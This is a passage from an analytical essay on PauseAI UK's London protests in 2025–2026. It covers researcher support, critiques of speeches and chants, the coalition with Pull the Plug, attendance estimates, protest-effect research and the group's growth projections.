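If PauseAI's protests had made it an embarrassment to serious people, researchers would presumably keep their distance. Miller wrote in 2026 that no prominent scientist had been associated with PauseAI a year earlier. Several have appeared at its events since:

- **David Krueger**, a machine-learning researcher, and **Connor Leahy**, a co-founder of the open-source AI research group EleutherAI, spoke at its London conference in June 2025. So did Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety.
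- **Stuart Russell** gave the keynote speech at its conference in the European Parliament in February 2026.
- **152 professors in Germany** signed a statement by PauseAI's German chapter that called on their government to support "red lines" for AI.

This support is real, but it is more for the campaign's warnings than for its protests. PauseAI advertised the London conference as three days "culminating in our biggest protest to date", which was the mock trial at Google DeepMind, so the guests probably knew they would be associated with a protest. But speaking at a conference doesn't commit anyone to the messages on the placards outside, and PauseAI UK's review does not say that Krueger or Leahy joined the protest. Russell spoke in a parliament building. The German professors endorsed red lines, which a person could support while opposing a pause.

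Miller would like his colleagues to do more. Before the November 2026 march, PauseAI UK called for "almost everyone in the London AI safety community" to come. London has hundreds of AI safety researchers, so their turnout would have been a good measure of what they think of protest. Mills mentions the march in a short report but doesn't say how many of them came.

### "I want these labs to stop"

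The most detailed criticism of a London protest comes from philh, a LessWrong user who wanted to like it. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* describes the February march, which was philh's first protest. philh believes that AI companies are close to building superintelligence and that everyone will die if they succeed, but is otherwise optimistic about AI and dislikes heavy government regulation. philh still supported the official demand that company heads back a pause in principle.

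The walking was pleasant. It felt good, philh wrote, to be in a crowd where many people were "on board with not committing suicide as a species". Most of the speeches were another matter:

- One speaker attacked monopolies and companies' duties to shareholders, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a monopoly or was publicly traded at the time.
- Another complained that nuclear reactors would power new data centres, as if that were obviously bad.
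- A host kept returning to threats to children, women and girls.

philh liked Fournes's speech but thought that "the sensible stuff got overshadowed by the dumb". The march as a whole felt like a generic left-wing protest against big technology companies, and philh objected to the word "generic" more than to the politics.

Transformer's report supports much of this. The speaker on monopolies seems to be Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices. Transformer's reporter noted that her speech "hardly touched on AI". PauseAI UK had promised talks by "scientists who deeply understand the technology". Fournes, who worked in deep learning for about ten years, fits that description, but Kent's expertise is in the digital economy.

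philh also had mixed reactions to the chants. philh thought "Pause AI! 'Cause we don't wanna die!" was excellent, but "Stop the slop!" was beside the point because bad AI-generated content wasn't the worry. "CEOs, back in the basement! Techbros, back in the basement!" drew an obscenity from philh, who deliberately left it in the published account because organisers who want "people like me to feel good about attending protests" should know how that chant sounds to such people.

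According to a commenter, the chant had already set off a long argument in PauseAI UK's chat about whether "techbro" helped or hurt the cause, and the people who wanted to drop it seemed to win. That is a small point in the chapter's favour, since it suggests that members care about the policy on tone. "Techbro" is also a strange word for PauseAI to use, because its director is an AI researcher, its chief executive is a former one, and it wants more people like them to join.

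philh still felt "broadly positive about PauseAI" and might attend another of its protests, but probably not one held jointly with a group philh disliked. philh is a friend of da Rui, the chapter's deputy director, and showed her the account before publishing it. A hostile stranger might have been harsher, but would also have been less use to the organisers, who can hardly hope to please everyone and might reasonably hope to please philh.

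Other marchers were happier. One had expected to feel conflicted but left trusting Miller and da Rui more. Another tried to bring the march's focus back to extinction by starting a chant, "Anyone builds it we all die, it is time to pause AI". It caught on a little, and the marcher thought this was the only thing that made attending worthwhile.

### The case for marching together

Miller expected misgivings about the alliance. Before the march, he wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that most people in AI safety like broad coalitions in theory but become uneasy when they meet the other members. He had found Pull the Plug's organisers sincere and had taken care to keep the two groups distinct. PauseAI UK had its own branding, sign-up page and demand about frontier AI. A separate sign-up form for the march began with how AI was changing work, writing and thought in Britain.

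These precautions protect PauseAI's name, but they don't address philh's complaint, which was about what people heard in the street. philh guessed that most of the speakers came through Pull the Plug and the smaller partners, and thought that speakers set the tone of a march more than the marchers do. If so, PauseAI needed an agreement about who would speak and for how long more than a separate web page.

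A full-time PauseAI volunteer who had left a job in AI research and development replied differently, saying that the march was mainly for the public, journalists and the politicians who hear from them, rather than for LessWrong's readers. The volunteer wrote that more people had come and that the "dilution cost was low". The volunteer also argued that people who worry about losing control over their jobs and lives can come to worry about humanity losing control altogether.

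The volunteer is right about the audience, and a speech that irritates philh may work well on a passer-by. But journalists were also in that audience, and the message was so diluted in Real Media's report of the march that the report did not mention extinction at all.

Arguing from the other side, Frieda Lurken of Pull the Plug told Transformer that there were "good points on both sides", and that campaigners could discuss AI's present effects alongside "less likely but very serious scenarios" without setting one against the other. She said the two camps had to come together to have an impact. PauseAI, however, disputes that the serious scenarios are "less likely". *you should come to the ai protest*, a forum post about a different protest for a conditional pause, also supported coalitions. It warned readers that they would meet people worried about water use and people who never use AI,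 but urged them to come anyway because coalitions are "a necessary part of dramatic and positive change".

Critics in the 2024 thread disagreed about whether PauseAI should broaden its campaign. One feared that an alliance with artists and copyright lobbyists would lead it to fight image generators, which pose no existential risk, and could help the largest companies by making data harder for independent researchers to use. Another thought PauseAI would never draw a respectable crowd until it put extinction "on the backburner" and attacked AI more broadly. A third person doubted that working alone was a real alternative, because if the allies were strong enough to take over the coalition, the people worried about extinction were probably too weak to win without them.

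Accounts differ on how far the allies came round to a pause. Fournes and da Rui wrote that people who had come to the march over present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at the closing assembly. philh recalled sitting at a table where three people worried mainly about extinction and three about other things. Another table reported that the point they could all agree on was that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps like WhatsApp. The final summary put extinction first in a long list.

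The volunteer whose account Extinction Rebellion UK published did use PauseAI's word, writing "We were asking for a pause." But she described the mood as "a collective intake of breath", which is quite different from a treaty enforced through the supply of chips.

### Who came in February?

Miller wrote in a review that PauseAI and Pull the Plug were "represented in equal numbers". One attendee guessed from online sign-ups and the look of the crowd that Pull the Plug's people outnumbered PauseAI's by about three to one.

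The sign-ups tend to support the attendee's account. An early version of PauseAI UK's page listed 24 people as going, and one titled "AI Safety March", presumably later, listed 92. If all 92 came, the rest of the crowd of 300 outnumbered them by a little more than two to one. But the page may have gained names after that, some supporters never register, and some of the others will have belonged to neither PauseAI nor Pull the Plug. The placards tend to support the opposite view. philh thought about half carried PauseAI's messages and a third Pull the Plug's, but organisers were handing them out, so the count may only reflect which group had printed more.

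Nobody can settle this without both groups' registration lists. Miller had better access to PauseAI's figures, but also more reason to want the answer to be "equal".

### Separate marches in the autumn

In autumn 2026 the two groups led separate marches two weeks apart, PauseAI in November and Pull the Plug in December. Mills, who reported on both, gives no reason for the separation, and neither does *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, Pull the Plug's page for the December event. Pull the Plug said it would march with "any and all organisations and individuals" concerned about AI's effects, which does not suggest that it meant to snub PauseAI.

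PauseAI and Pull the Plug had plainly different styles. PauseAI put the word "extinction" in the name of its march. Pull the Plug invited people to join climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student blocs, which would fit poorly with PauseAI UK's rule of strict political neutrality. The December crowd followed giant heads of Musk and Mark Zuckerberg to Downing Street.

If the figure of about 1,000 for PauseAI's march is even roughly right, PauseAI drew more people under its own name than the coalition had in February, and the critic who said that only a broader attack on AI could draw a crowd was wrong. But PauseAI's message was also much easier to promote by then, after the September resignation and warnings from Anthropic, so the comparison can't show that the alliance had been holding it back.

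The two causes still overlapped. According to Mills, PauseAI's marchers wanted a moratorium until there were "democratic controls" as well as safety protocols, and some placards at Pull the Plug's march read "Stop AI before it stops us".

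## Do the protests change public opinion?

Critics and defenders of PauseAI's tone both assume that its protests affect what other people think. A protest can persuade people who see it or read about it, mobilise people who are already worried by giving them something to do and others to do it with, and influence politicians, who may take a crowd as a sign that votes are at stake. A march could recruit many volunteers from among the already worried without changing anyone's mind.

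PauseAI UK aims mainly to mobilise people who are worried about AI. In the review of its first year, the group wrote that persuading more of the public was not its "comparative advantage". Other organisations already spend heavily on mass communication, and the group expects the public to be persuaded mostly by progress in AI. It sees its job as making good use of whatever concern exists by "always organising the biggest protest possible" and looking after volunteers. This strategy depends on AI's progress worrying people and on worried people coming to protests, so a poll showing that a march changed no minds would not refute it.

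### The bell curve

PauseAI UK pictures a bell curve of how much evidence people need before they worry about superhuman AI. A few people need hardly any, a few need an overwhelming amount, and most fall in between. On this view, more people start to worry as AI improves and the evidence mounts.

Suppose people's thresholds for worrying about AI follow a normal distribution. Evidence three standard deviations below the average threshold would worry roughly 0.13 per cent of people. The share rises to 2.3 per cent at two standard deviations below, 16 per cent at one, and 50 per cent at the average. The first step multiplies the number of worried people by 17, the second by 7 and the third by only 3. PauseAI UK expects concern to grow "commensurately" with exponential progress in AI. That could be roughly true for a while among the earliest people to worry, but it can't last, because the number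 of people left to worry shrinks.

Polls suggest that Britain is already well past that early stage. In October 2023, when PauseAI's London protests drew a few dozen people at most, Campaign for AI Safety publicised a YouGov poll for ControlAI, a group that lobbies for limits on advanced AI. In it, 74 per cent of respondents thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human abilities, and 60 per cent backed a global ban on AI smarter than humans. A campaign group's poll may have used favourable wording, but even half that support would be millions of people. The crowds stayed small because few of those people cared enough to spend a Saturday protesting, so the model needs a second curve for willingness to act.

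Public concern may not rise steadily with AI's abilities. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a technology founder's essay on LessWrong, cites Seismic Foundation research in which public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. AI improved quickly in that time, so concern should have risen if it followed AI's abilities. But it is unclear from the essay whether both figures come from the same question, and a change of wording could explain much of the drop.

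### Does talk of extinction move people?

Nobody seems to have polled people before and after a PauseAI protest in London, and a national poll would probably have missed any effect. If the February 2026 march had changed the minds of 10,000 people, more than 30 for every marcher, that would be about 0.02 per cent of British adults. A poll of 2,000 people can easily be wrong by two percentage points. The closest evidence comes from experiments on what campaigners say.

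Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, ran the most relevant study in March 2026. According to the LessWrong essay, it was a preregistered randomised trial of 3,467 British adults. Participants read about harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people responded more to harms already happening.

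Existential risk also came last in an earlier test with 1,063 respondents, reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), though jobs and children came out strongest there. The paper suggests that this is because people push away thoughts of their own death and find exponential change hard to imagine, and because extinction leaves nobody to rescue.

These results count against PauseAI's slogans, but they do not justify the essay's conclusion that campaigners cannot build public pressure on extinction risk. The essay contrasts the 300 people at the February march with more than 1,800 signatures on a petition against a data centre in Pennsylvania, though signing a petition takes far less time than marching. A march of 1,000 also needs only about one Briton in 70,000, so a message can draw that many people even if it does not interest the average reader. The average reader's indifference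 would matter much more for a march of a million, which needs about one in 70.

Persuading people and getting them to act also seem to require different messages. The same essay cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi on 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Social Change Lab also found, according to Transformer, that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. In its review, PauseAI UK accepts some of this, saying that many people will care more about automation or killer robots than about extinction. It treats those fears as a "stepping stone".

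One LessWrong commenter, writing about PauseAI in general, argued that street protests tell onlookers very little and that most people are wary of an organised crowd with a strange cause. A leaflet can at least direct people to more information. A defender replied that people who hand out PauseAI leaflets find the public hostile to AI, and that most of the pushback comes from people who think social change is impossible. Neither offered any data, although the defender said anyone with a clipboard could collect some within a week.

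### Lessons from other movements

Research on other protests is better, but much of it concerns disruptive tactics that PauseAI forbids. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which participants learned about more and less extreme protests for causes that included animal rights and opposition to abortion. Participants supported a movement less when its members blocked roads or damaged property, mainly because they identified with it less. In five of the six, they also supported the cause itself less. The dilemma in the title is that the same tactics attract attention.

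*Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss of public support for climate policies* (Social Change Lab, 2022) reports three YouGov surveys of about 2,000 people each, taken around protests by Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked roads and oil terminals. The surveys found no drop in support for climate policies. They rule out only a large backlash, because samples of that size are too small to detect a change of one or two percentage points.

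Animal rights protests had more mixed effects. Rogers, Özden and colleagues found that when activists disrupted the 2023 Grand National horse race, the issue became more prominent but the other signs were mixed. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* found that disruption may worsen attitudes in the short term, but cited newer research in which the backlash did not last. Social Change Lab has an interest in this question. Its funding proposal for the AI experiments, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists among its donors the Climate Emergency Fund, which supports disruptive climate activism.

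Disruption by one group can also help another, which researchers call a positive radical flank effect. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, for a week in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from about 50 to 53 per cent. Surveying the same people twice let the researchers detect a smaller change than they could have with separate samples, but they had no comparison group that had missed the protests.

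These findings don't apply directly to PauseAI. Its London protests are lawful, so Feinberg and colleagues' results give little reason to expect a backlash. But those results show only that a polite protest does better than an extreme one, not that it wins anyone over. The radical flank effect depended on people hearing about Just Stop Oil, and a march of a few hundred people in King's Cross gets less attention than a blocked motorway. It is also unclear whether PauseAI counts as the moderate group or the radical one. It is moderate compared with Stop AI, and so might benefit from the effect, but its demands, rather than its behaviour, make it radical compared with a think tank that drafts testing rules.

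The most relevant study on lawful protest concerns the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013) compared places where rain kept people at home that day with dry places that had been equally likely to get rain. Because the rain was unrelated to local politics, this comparison separated the effect of a bigger rally from the effect of living somewhere conservative. The study estimated that each additional protester led to between 7 and 14 additional Republican votes in the 2010 elections.

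If that ratio held for PauseAI's November 2026 march, 1,000 people would produce 7,000 to 14,000 votes, or between 11 and 22 in each of Britain's 650 constituencies. Even that is probably too high, because the Tea Party had a major party to vote for, sympathetic television coverage and an election the following year. Still, the study supports PauseAI UK's emphasis on mobilising, because the Tea Party rallies seem to have worked largely by recruiting activists who stayed active afterwards.

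### How Europe turned against modified crops

Campaigners for a pause have a more encouraging precedent in the European protests against genetically modified crops. *Go Mobilize* (2023), an Effective Altruism Forum study of that history, draws on 70 to 80 hours of research and a survey of six historians. Its author had taken part in AI protests and thanked Alistair Stewart, who organised the first one in London, for comments.

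Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to genetically modified crops rose from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain and from 46 to 65 per cent in France. Supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their products, national governments imposed bans, and from 1999 Europe had an unofficial moratorium on new approvals. The author found no protests of tens of thousands of people in the late 1990s. Small groups made the news by taking over Monsanto's headquarters dressed as superheroes, or by protesting naked at a World Food Summit.

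Public opinion can shift substantially toward a small movement's position. But this shift coincided with "trigger events", including mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which had no logical connection to the safety of modified crops. Newspapers also became more hostile. The history can't show how much of the 18-point rise in Britain was due to protesters. PauseAI UK also doesn't allow protests such as occupying a company's headquarters.

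Protesters against genetically modified food also had an easier task than PauseAI. The food offered shoppers few obvious benefits, and any European government could restrict it alone, whereas PauseAI wants an international treaty. The author concluded that a pause would be hard to win soon, mainly because the movement lacked political allies. It has since gained more of them in Britain. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026), 125 parliamentarians, 93 of them at Westminster, had signed ControlAI's statement by May 2026. ControlAI recruited them in under 18 months, almost entirely through cold outreach.

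PauseAI UK has also made some headway in Parliament, mostly by methods other than protest. Joseph Miller believes that three MPs used its notes in the December 2025 debate on AI safety, and one of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later tabled an amendment it had proposed. Two MPs and one member of the House of Lords attended its film screening in Parliament. Protests may have helped by showing that the group had supporters, but ControlAI's record suggests that a campaign can win over MPs without protests.

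### Could a million people march?

PauseAI UK's most ambitious scenario ends with a million people marching in Westminster and the prime minister agreeing to open negotiations for a pause. The group says attendance at its protests has doubled "approximately every 7 months". At that rate, growing from the 300 people who attended in February 2026 to a million would take about 11.7 doublings, or 82 months, so the march would take place in December 2032.

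The march of 21 November 2026 was ahead of this schedule. Doubling every seven months from 300 would have meant about 700 people, and the reported attendance was roughly 1,000. Both Mills and the Venezuelan newspaper CiudadCCS gave that figure, the latter the day after the march in *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* (2026), though they may have taken it from the same source. CiudadCCS described a mostly young crowd walking from near the BBC to Downing Street. PauseAI UK had hoped for at least twice February's turnout and seems to have achieved that easily.

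The protests' growth rate depends mostly on whom one counts in February. Going from 300 to 1,000 people in just under nine months means doubling every five months. But February's march was a joint one. If only half the marchers came for PauseAI, the doubling time is about three months, and if Pull the Plug's total of 500 is right, it is nearly nine. Miller has conceded that the figures are rough and that he didn't mean the seven months to be precise. He also said that the February 2025 protest was small because he had been too busy to put much work into it, and that attendance always depends heavily on the work put into organising. That supports his case for funding organisers, but it makes crowd size a poor measure of public concern.

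A bigger problem, raised by a sympathetic LessWrong commenter, is that steady doubling may be too slow for people who expect AI to become uncontrollable within a few years. The commenter cited an AI Futures Project forecast that AI would outperform top human experts by about February 2029. If attendance doubles every seven months, a march at that point would draw around 10,000 people, a hundredth of the number the scenario reaches in 2032. Starting instead from 1,000 in November 2026 gives about 15,000, or 42,000 if attendance doubles every five months.

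PauseAI UK's scenario gets round this by assuming a serious but survivable AI catastrophe that frightens millions of people, after which the group immediately calls a protest. The commenter gave the doubling a 50 per cent chance of continuing, such a disaster 10 per cent and a government response 10 per cent, which multiply to 0.5 per cent. Miller objected that the last two are linked, since a government is much more likely to act after a disaster, and he put the chance of a disaster at about 30 per cent. With his figure and a 50 per cent chance of a government response, the result is 7.5 per cent. Miller is right about the link, but success would still be unlikely, and neither calculation accounts for whether Britain could bring the United States and China into a treaty.

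### What happened in September 2026

Events in September 2026 provided a rough test of the bell-curve model. News of AI agents hacking companies was already circulating when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and PauseAI's campaign then gained the tens of thousands of sign-ups that Foot reported. Miller credited Coxon, saying, "Suddenly the message clicks." PauseAI had been delivering much the same message outside offices in London for three years.

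The surge fits PauseAI UK's expectation that outside events would persuade people, although the event that mattered most was an insider's resignation rather than a new AI capability. Extinction was the weakest message in Social Change Lab's experiment in March, yet six months later a warning of extinction brought in more people than PauseAI had ever recruited. Perhaps the warning is more convincing when it comes from a researcher who gives up a job to deliver it than when it appears in a survey.

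Few of the new supporters marched. "Tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, so even if everyone at the November march had joined in September, no more than one in 20 of the recruits took part. Many presumably live far from London, and signing up online takes little effort.

British polls can't show how much the wider public changed its mind that month, because the most recent ones predate the surge. Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 adults from 12 to 15 June for King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026). Of these, 42 per cent said they deliberately limit their use of AI, largely because of concerns about privacy and security. Responsible AI UK, which co-published the survey, said people were becoming more cautious. In *UK Compass*, another 2026 survey, 85 per cent wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and only 10 per cent had confidence in voluntary industry guidelines.

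The questions in these surveys all differed from the 2023 poll's, so the results don't establish a trend. They do show that wariness of AI was widespread before any PauseAI protest drew more than a few dozen people, and that much of it has little to do with extinction. When researchers asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction, without suggesting any, only about 9 per cent mentioned AI, compared with 58 per cent for climate change. Many people will agree with a pollster that AI needs strict limits without having thought of it as a threat to their lives. However, *UK Compass* reports that people who favour regulation are more likely to vote and to be politically active, which is encouraging for organisers.

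Politicians also seem to have reacted to the warnings rather than to the protest. IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) reported on 12 September, three days before PauseAI gathered at Downing Street, that more than 70 MPs and peers were pressing the prime minister to support restrictions on superintelligence. On the day of the protest, his deputy, Louise Haigh, told the Trades Union Congress in Brighton that the government had to "heed the warnings" of people "at the forefront" of developing the technology, by which she meant people like Coxon rather than the protesters.

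PauseAI's best reply is that some group had to be ready for a rise in public concern. A few months earlier, Da Rui and Fournes had argued in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026) that the AI safety community should treat building a movement as a core part of its work. PauseAI UK had also written that its name recognition would bring people in whenever concern rose. In September it had a sign-up page, volunteers and a director whom reporters could ring, and it got a crowd to Downing Street within days. A group founded that week could hardly have done the same, though without PauseAI, ControlAI or Pull the Plug might have taken in some of the recruits.

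PauseAI UK was so short of money that it could have closed before the moment it had spent three years preparing for. The international organisation could fund the British chapter only until the end of June 2026, and an early appeal raised about £5,000 towards yearly costs of £100,000. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* asked what volunteers had been told about PauseAI having money only until October. A year earlier, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Leicht had called the push for a popular movement "serious, well-funded, set up to gain traction", and thought it likely to do more harm than good. He was right about the traction, but the British chapter was not well funded.
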